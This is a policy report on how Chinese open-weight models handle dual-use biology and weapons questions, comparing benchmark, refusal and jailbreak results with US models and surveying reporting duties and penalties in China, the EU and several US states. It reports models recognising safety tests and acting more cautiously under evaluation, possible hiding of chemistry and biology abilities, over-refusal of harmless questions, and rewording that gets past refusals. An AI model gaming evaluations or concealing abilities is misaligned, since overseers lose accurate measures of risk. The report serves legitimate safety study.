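Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, so most of the public evidence on how their models handle weapons questions comes from outsiders, mainly in the United States. Tests from 2026 suggest that the best Chinese open-weight models nearly match leading American ones in scientific knowledge, and that a downloaded Chinese model answers dangerous biology questions much more often than an American chatbot. These tests include no separate results for chemical or nuclear weapons.

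### The Chinese benchmarks

CAICT and the AIIA launched their AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. According to CAICT's January 2026 research report, the benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attacking a model. The items cover more than 30 types of risk in three groups: red lines, data security and social ethics. In 2025 CAICT reorganized the benchmark into five areas, one of them called "frontier". Weapons knowledge would fit best there, but the report contains no weapons results.

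CAICT's own survey of testing around the world lists the AIIA's benchmark as a test of content safety. It puts tests of dangerous abilities in a separate category, where its only examples are Western, namely METR and an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also describes a Western proposal to disguise tests as routine tasks, which could reveal abilities in chemistry and biology that a model would otherwise hide. CAICT does not report having run such a test itself.

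In July 2025, CAICT released ratings of the risk that 15 models would produce harmful computer code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, it rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. CAICT's dataset for coding models has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. The ratings don't measure risks involving pathogens.

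Most of CAICT's other published results do not name the model tested. An exception is a joint test with Ant Group, which found sensitive content in 6 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. CAICT also reported that attacks raised one unnamed Chinese model's rate of harmful output by 200 per cent. Without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 1 per cent to 3 or from 20 per cent to 60.

Registration for the 2026 round is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can skip it. The tests that ChinAI highlights from the announcement cover coding models, smartphones, agents and development platforms.

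A research centre of the industry ministry, MIIT, began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a newer benchmark, as Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). The centre plans to test content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and to cover 31 risks in five categories. It has probably adopted the list in GB/T 45654, which also has 31 risks in five categories and leaves out weapons. The centre had no results in July because it had not yet built the benchmark.

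Neither benchmark appears to test weapons knowledge. In China, researchers such as those at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have done that testing.

### Knowledge and refusal

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and learns to refuse later, so it can do well on a knowledge test and badly on a refusal test, or the reverse. Refusal tests measure how often a model complies, and many don't check whether its answers are correct.

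Refusal rates matter most for hosted services, while knowledge matters most for open-weight models, because users who download them can remove the refusals. Suppose one model could correctly answer 90 out of 100 dangerous questions but refuses 95 per cent of them, while another could answer 40 and refuses 10 per cent. If the refusals fall evenly across the questions, the first gives 4 or 5 correct answers and the second gives 36, so the second is more dangerous as a chatbot. With the refusals removed, the first gives 90 correct answers and the second gives 40.

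Refusals can also distort scores on knowledge tests. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) gave several models 1,273 multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4 per cent, about the same as guessing, but a filter had blocked 757 of the questions. The model answered 65.1 per cent of the rest correctly. Even that figure may be misleading, because the blocked questions were probably not typical of the whole set.

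SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested an unreleased model that outscored every human expert on virology questions. But the model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could not fully assess its ability in that area.

### How much Chinese models know

Chinese models had considerable knowledge of virology by early 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a score of 38.6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the average for human experts and a little below the score of OpenAI's o3.

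The 2026 models do very well on Agarwal's easier questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.9 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 86.7 per cent, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4o at 85.0 per cent. Since GPT-4o dates from 2024, the test is probably too easy to separate the strongest current models. The questions are also public, so developers may have trained their models on them, deliberately or not.

These scores give some evidence of whether developers followed TC260's advice to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology data strictly, their small models did little better than guessing on a similar test. Moonshot and DeepSeek evidently did not remove that much. They may still have used a narrower filter aimed at the most dangerous documents, since GPT-4o also scored 85 per cent even though OpenAI had built a filter for CBRN material for it.

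The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has compared the models' general scientific ability. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, as reported in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) (Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name). GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. FrontierScience asks for short answers to problems at the level of international science olympiads.

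| Model | Developer | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 91.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 90.4 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 90.9 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 95.5 | 79.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 92.9 | 83.0 |

CAISI switched off the American companies' service-level filters for these tests, so refusals should have had less effect on the scores. The Chinese models scored slightly lower on FrontierScience, but the gap of about five points between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance. General science scores are only an indirect measure of weapons knowledge, since a model can solve olympiad problems without knowing how to work with a virus.

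In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier across all subjects, including programming and mathematics. It found GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly equal to a model OpenAI released six months earlier. The safety non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

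### How often they refuse

The gap in refusals is wider. CAISI sent a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and several American models. An AI grader counted how many responses fully complied. A second measure was how many of the keywords expected in a detailed answer appeared in each response.

GLM-5.2 answered weapons questions less often than the two other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. Publicly known prompts meant to get around refusals tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI measured only compliance and detail, so a detailed but wrong answer counted against a model as much as a correct one. Given its science scores, GLM-5.2 probably got many of the answers right.

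SaferAI's result was worse than CAISI's, with GLM-5.2 refusing none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. One likely reason for the difference is that CAISI asked questions while SaferAI set tasks. CAISI saw the same contrast in its own cyber tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused tasks that involved working step by step on exploiting a software flaw, which did not state a harmful purpose.

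Agarwal's results also suggest that Chinese models handle obvious abuse fairly well. On a general set of harmful requests, reworded to get past refusals, Kimi K3 scored 0.048 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.032 (lower is safer). GPT-4o scored 0.053 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.203, so by this measure the Chinese models were at least as safe as these two American models.

Chinese models seem weakest on specialised requests that look like ordinary science. This would be expected if developers prepare for Chinese registration tests, which require a 95 per cent refusal rate on forbidden content but do not require any questions about weapons. Such requests are also technically harder to filter, because the filter has to detect dangerous biology when the user has not stated a harmful intention.

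SecureBio built a test to measure how well models make that distinction. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three groups:

- 249 questions on the most dangerous subjects, which a model should refuse for everyone
- 149 on research that someone could misuse, which a model should answer only for verified researchers
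- 144 on harmless biology, some of it close to dangerous subjects, which a model should always answer

SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. Across the first two groups of questions, the least cautious model refused under 10 per cent and the most cautious refused almost 100 per cent. The strictest models were all closed, and no open-weight model refused as many as half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and none answered fewer than 75 per cent.

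Strict models lose fairly little usefulness. SecureBio found that most of their mistaken refusals were on borderline questions rather than plainly harmless biology. A Chinese developer could probably make its model refuse considerably more dangerous questions before students and doctors noticed much difference.

### Hosted services and downloaded copies

Most of these tests compare a Chinese model without a filter to an American model with one. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, but it used the American models through the companies' own services, with the public safeguards on. It warns that the Chinese companies' services might give different results.

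Agarwal tested Kimi K3 both through Moonshot's service and from its published weights on another company's servers. Moonshot's filter returned empty answers to 93.1 per cent of the dual-use biology questions. On a separate set of general safety questions, Moonshot's service refused 98 per cent of the unsafe ones and 70 per cent of the harmless ones. Without the filter, the model refused 86.5 per cent of the unsafe questions and 4 per cent of the harmless ones.

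On this evidence, Moonshot's service is too strict for a biology student, while the downloadable model has no such filter. The numbers may be unreliable because Agarwal worked alone and the audit's appendix gives different refusal figures for the general questions without explaining why. The hosted version also reasoned before answering and the downloadable one did not, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

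CAISI's comparison is still a fair description of what people can get. Anyone can run GLM-5.2 without a filter, while the public version of Opus 4.8 comes with Anthropic's filters switched on. But the comparison is misleading about how careful Chinese and American developers are, because the two models differ in openness as well as nationality. SecureBio's results suggest that openness explains a good part of the gap, since none of the open-weight models it tested refused even half of the dangerous questions. A better comparison would test GLM-5.2 against an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, with both running on the evaluator's own machines.

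Alibaba's Qwen models are a notable gap in the 2026 evidence. CAISI included none in its biology comparison, although Qwen models made up more than half of those in CAICT's 2025 coding tests.

### National interests and secret questions

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American companies selling more AI. Its early work on Chinese models reads partly like a case against buying them. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their censorship could threaten national security. In a December evaluation, CAISI (2025) scored models on how often they agreed with Communist Party talking points.

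The July 2026 assessment is more even-handed. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that no publicly available attack could hijack it when it worked as an agent. CAISI's emphasis on these favourable findings suggests that it was not only trying to discredit a Chinese company. Two non-government organisations, SaferAI and SecureBio, also found weak refusals in GLM-5.2 and in open-weight models generally.

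Politics may have more influence over what CAISI publishes than over what it measures. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its results on how Chinese models manipulate their output. The choice of subject also limits the evidence on weapons questions. The American and British governments tested Kimi K3 together in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about hacking.

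CAICT has its own interests. It answers to a ministry that promotes the AI industry, and it needs companies to volunteer. Anonymous results make volunteering easier, but they also protect a company whose model performs poorly.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep their questions secret. A published list of the most dangerous questions in biology would help someone who wanted to cause harm decide what to study, and developers could train their models to refuse exactly those questions. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether CAISI's questions were dangerous, and Zhipu cannot easily contest the result. CAISI found no safeguard results in Zhipu's own published material. SecureBio shares its questions on request with AI developers and verified researchers, which is a reasonable compromise.

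Honest testing can look like misuse to the company that runs the model. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after the audit sent biology questions to its models. Independent evaluators without an agreement with the company can lose access mid-study, which favours governments and well-connected organisations.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that, in a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's responses to staged scenarios about misconduct and judged that the model had recognised the test in all of them. Those scenarios were not about biology, but if a model also recognises a biology test and becomes more careful, its refusal rate in ordinary use will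 be lower than the published one.

Hosted models can change after they are tested. In SecureBio's tests, the refusal score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30 per cent over three months after Google added a filter, while the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. The weights of a downloadable model are fixed once published, so CAISI's findings still apply to every unaltered copy of GLM-5.2. Newer models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro need their own tests, which should include questions in Chinese, a language SecureBio has not yet covered.

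## Legal duties, incident reports and penalties in China, Europe and the United States

Chinese law makes AI companies liable for what their services put out and for how they react when they discover illegal use. No Chinese law punishes a developer because its model scores well on a virology test or answers most questions about pathogens. Neither the main regulation on generative AI nor the Cybersecurity Law mentions nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so officials would have to use provisions written for other purposes to punish a company for helping someone make them.

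### Illegal content and illegal use

The closest duty is in Article 14 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which requires providers to report illegal use of their services. The Measures do not set a deadline in hours or name a single office to contact. Article 16 divides supervision among the departments for the internet, police, industry, education and several other fields.

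An accurate explanation of how to make a poison gas would probably be illegal under Article 4. Such an explanation does not advocate terrorism or extremism, which the article forbids, but the article also forbids content that other laws prohibit. Penalties come from other laws too. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

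Most of the fines come from the Cybersecurity Law. Article 48 bars people from using networks to publish information about producing or selling "prohibited or controlled items" (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The ban would very likely cover instructions for a chemical weapon. Under Article 49, a network operator that discovers banned information from its users must stop transmitting it, delete it, keep records and report it.

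An operator that fails to do so risks a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000 (about $7,000 to $74,000). If it refuses to correct the failure or the case is serious, the fine is RMB 500,000 to 2 million. If the consequences are exceptionally severe, the fine is RMB 2 million to 10 million (up to about $1.5 million), and the authorities also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke a licence. The managers responsible then pay up to RMB 1 million each.

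A company might argue that a chatbot's private answer is not information that a user has published. Article 9 of the Interim Measures weakens that defence, because it makes providers responsible as producers of online content. Article 49 still fits the case poorly, because the legislature wrote it for posts that many people can see, and help with a weapon is dangerous even if only one person reads it.

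The current version of the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) lists higher fines and wider reach outside China among the changes. Previously, the maximum fine for an operator that failed to deal with banned information was RMB 500,000. The amendment also added Article 20, the law's first provision on AI, which calls for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article describes what the state will do and places no duties on developers.

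### Four hours for a network failure

China's strictest deadlines are in the rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) explains that ordinary network operators have four hours to report an incident to the provincial office of the CAC, while operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour. These deadlines apply at all four severity levels. The operator must also send a full account within 30 days of closing the case.

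China's cyber incident reporting rules cover events that harm networks, information systems or their data and also damage the country, society or the economy. A chatbot that gives a customer advice on poisoning people fits this definition poorly, because its own systems and data are unharmed. The criteria for the gravest incidents do include the spread of illegal information, but Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* shows that this criterion concerns senior Party and government systems and major news websites. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would fit the rules much better, because it is a data breach.

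Regulations on network data that took effect in January 2025 might also apply to the chatbot. They require a company to report within 24 hours if it discovers a security defect or similar risk in its product that threatens national security or the public interest. Latham & Watkins considers this broader than the four-hour rule because it includes dangers that have not yet caused harm. Officials could treat a safeguard that fails on questions about chemical weapons as such a defect, though they are not known to have done so. A company could reply that "defect" means a flaw that lets hackers in.

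Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the incident rules create no new substantive duties, because earlier laws already required companies to report. The rules also have no penalties of their own, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*. An operator that fails to report faces fines under the Cybersecurity Law and the data laws, while an operator that protected its systems properly and reported on time may get a lighter penalty.

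Chinese AI companies must report both network failures and misuse of their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes these reports as often due at short notice, which is accurate for network failures but mostly not for model misuse.

### Emergency plans and exports

China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, includes AI security among the dangers that officials must prepare for. It sets out how government departments should monitor, report and respond to emergencies. The plan could shape the response to an attack planned with AI, but it sets no fine for the AI's developer.

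Export control is the only one of these areas where Chinese law explicitly addresses weapons of mass destruction. Companies need a licence from the Ministry of Commerce to export listed dual-use goods, technology or services. Article 12 of the Export Control Law of 2020 extends this requirement to unlisted items if the exporter knows or should know that they might help someone design, make or use weapons of mass destruction, or carry out terrorism.

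A Chinese company whose chatbot helped a foreign customer with a nerve agent could in principle fall under Article 12, since the law covers services and technical knowledge as well as goods. It would be hard to prove what the company should have known about one user of an automated service. The article also doesn't cover a Chinese user inside China. It is unclear whether it applies to a free download, because the developer doesn't know who the recipients are.

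| Chinese rule | Duty | Authority | Penalty | Does it reach AI help with weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Interim Measures | Stop illegal output and use, keep records, report | CAC, police and other departments | Fines under other laws, or warnings and suspension of service | Indirectly, as illegal content or use |
| Cybersecurity Law | Remove and report banned information, and report network incidents | CAC, telecommunications authorities and police | Up to RMB 10 million, closure or loss of licence | Indirectly, as banned information |
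| Incident reporting rules | Report harm to networks, systems or data, usually within four hours | Provincial CAC office | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law and data laws | Not unless systems or data also suffer harm |
| National emergency plan | Prepare for emergencies and respond to them | Central and local governments | None for developers | Indirectly, through the official response |
| Export controls | Obtain a licence before supplying controlled or suspicious items abroad | Ministry of Commerce | Up to ten times the value of the deal, or up to RMB 5 million if it is small or nil | Directly for weapons, but only for exports |

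### Sharing warnings, and a promised AI law

The frameworks recommend more than these laws require. In Framework 1.0, TC260 recommended a system for developers, service providers and officials to report and share information about AI risks, threats and incidents. It also recommended emergency plans and drills. After the release of Framework 3.0, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry groups could pass incident notices to security firms and the companies that use their products, China National Radio reported.

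A system like this could help against a user who splits a dangerous question among several chatbots. But the companies would need to share details about the user, and the law makes that difficult. Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids operators from giving personal information to others without the person's consent, unless nobody can identify the person from it. Companies could still warn each other about a method of getting round safeguards without saying who used it.

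China may turn some of this advice into law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Developers and operators should strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上"安全阀* (2026). Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision with some room for mistakes.

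Incident disclosure is the most relevant part. If companies were legally required to disclose misuse, they would have to report a weapons case because of what their model had done, and officials would no longer need to fit the case into rules on banned information. Wang did not specify whom companies should tell, how quickly, or what would happen to companies that failed to report, and the account of the speech does not mention weapons.

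On 31 July, a spokesman for the same agency had already promised to speed up the legislation, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported. In August, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. The day after Wang spoke, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

Wang also called for countries to coordinate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). ifeng reports that the Chinese and American presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If someone used a Chinese model to plan an attack in the United States, or an American model to plan one in China, the channel would be useful, provided that both governments count misuse as an incident.

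### The EU's rules for the most powerful models

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A Chinese company that offers such a model in the EU has the same duties, even if it publishes the weights.

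The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The EU has delayed other parts of the AI Act. The new dates for "high-risk" systems, such as certain uses of AI in employment or medical devices, are December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, but her complaint is about overregulation of those systems, not about weapons.

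The preamble mentions weapons, but the articles on these models do not. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. A company that does not sign it must show compliance another way. The Code lists CBRN as one of four risks that a company must always assess, along with cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR's template, which follows the Code closely, defines the CBRN risk as enabling attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

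The European definition is close to TC260's 2024 sentence about non-experts, and both texts cover the stages from design to use. But the European definition also includes increasing the impact a malicious actor could achieve. It would therefore cover a trained chemist who used AI to make an attack deadlier, which matters because some of the suspicious users in Anthropic's September report were scientists.

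The company must define levels of risk for CBRN, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and state which safeguards each level requires. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable and must not go ahead if it isn't. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company sets its own risk levels, as it does under the voluntary company policies, but an official can now demand to see its reasoning.

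The Code's requirement to protect weights exempts any model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The exemption is logical, since nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free, but it means that stronger open releases by DeepSeek or Moonshot can reduce the number of European and American models that companies must guard.

The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A lack of staff may limit enforcement in practice. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and only some of them are likely to know much about chemistry or biology.

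### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the main duties come from three states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, by carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

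The law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A company can therefore compare its model's answer with what a person could find without AI, whereas TC260's term "greatly" sets no such baseline. The exclusion is still open to argument, because facts scattered through forty public papers are available in one sense, but a model that selects and combines them has done much of the work that a novice could not do.

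The 50-person threshold is fairly high for a chemical attack. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and severely injured about 50, so it would only narrowly have exceeded the threshold.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. A company can be fined if it removes a biology filter that it promised in its framework to keep. No comparable penalty applies to companies that break the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. However, SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model, and it does not require an independent audit.

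New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to occur in one of two ways, one of which was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. Developer registration has opened, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), which gives the same revenue threshold of $500 million.

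Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). An auditor could discover that a company had skipped the biological tests in its own framework. California has to rely on its attorney general, or on employees protected by its whistleblower rules, to uncover such a lapse.

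### A planned chemical attack

On Monday, a reviewer at a large AI company reads a weekend conversation in which the company's chatbot helped a user with a toxic chemical. The user's other messages describe a crowded building. A staff chemist says the help was real, but nobody has been hurt so far.

In China, the company already has a duty to report, because Article 14 of the Interim Measures covers illegal use even if no one is injured, and planning a chemical attack is plainly illegal. The sensible course is to call the police and the provincial CAC office at once. If the motive looks political or ideological, the Counterterrorism Law of 2015 also requires companies and individuals to report suspected terrorists promptly. The 24-hour rule on product defects might also apply, but the four-hour rule would not.

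The AI-specific laws in Europe and America mostly apply after someone has been hurt. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to health. If a safeguard failed but no such harm had occurred, the company would have to reconsider its risk assessment but would not yet have an incident to report. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting services to tell the police promptly about a suspected crime that threatens life, but lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as one of these services.

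California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but a plan has not yet caused harm. On a plain reading, the law's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life also applies only if there has been a critical safety incident. New York's amended law probably works the same way. American companies may voluntarily give the police a user's messages in an emergency that threatens life, and most would surely do so in this case. If a company's published framework promised to call the police, failing to call would violate SB 53.

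Suppose the company says nothing and the user carries out the attack on Thursday, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 70.

| Place | While it is only a plan | After the attack | Maximum cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Report to the authorities, with no fixed number of hours | The same duty | RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million), closure or loss of licence, and up to RMB 1 million for each manager responsible |
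| EU | No incident report under the AI Act, but possibly a prompt report to police | AI Office, within 10 days of learning of the model's role in a death, under the Code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Probably no duty | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are still in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
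| New York, from 2027 | Probably no duty | The state's new AI office, within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The Chinese duty starts earliest, and Europe has the largest fine. China's fine is small for a company the size of Alibaba, but the closure of its chatbot would be a significant penalty. From 2028, an Illinois audit might also reveal a case that the company had concealed.

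These penalties cover only failures to report or to follow the rules on risk. Victims could also sue, and prosecutors might bring charges if employees had knowingly helped. In both China and the West, a company that reported promptly could still have to explain why its model gave the help.

If the attacker used a downloaded model, the developer would probably learn about the model's role from the police or the news. In China it might have no duty to report, because Article 14 may not cover a company that only publishes weights. In Europe and California its duties would depend mainly on the model's size, and the reporting period would begin when the developer learned what had happened.

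### Weak guidance or a ready instrument?

Some of this evidence supports the view that the Chinese approach is weak. A company could ignore the weapons passages in all three frameworks, pass its registration tests and break no law. In November 2026 the government was still promising to speed up work on an AI law it had announced in 2023.

The opposite view is that formal penalties are a poor measure of the CAC's power. A general chatbot needs the CAC's acceptance before launch, so an official worried about chemical weapons can ask questions and delay the filing without citing any weapons rule. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law also lets officials summon a company's head for an "interview" when they find a significant security risk, and the company must make the changes they require. Chinese regulators have used such interviews with internet companies for years, and the companies rarely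 resist in public.

Guidance can also become binding quickly, as the labelling rules did in under a year. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, similarly sees the amended Cybersecurity Law as putting into statute what officials had learned from scattered earlier regulations. His article, from the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, is translated in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. Tang Ning described another route, in which industry groups write their own standards, some of which later become national standards.

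Zou's example is less persuasive for weapons. Only a general commitment to monitor and supervise AI reached the statute, with no test, threshold or fine. The labelling rules quickly became binding because officials knew exactly what they wanted companies to do. They have not yet decided what weapons knowledge a model may contain, which results are too dangerous, or who should check them.

The CAC has real informal power, but outsiders cannot see how it uses it. No public record shows that it has delayed a filing or summoned a company over biological or chemical risks. It may have done so privately, though its published tests suggest that it has other priorities. Those priorities could change without an AI law. TC260 could add weapons questions to the registration standard or cover them in a technical document like the one it published in February 2024. Companies that wanted to launch a chatbot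 would then probably start testing for these risks within months.
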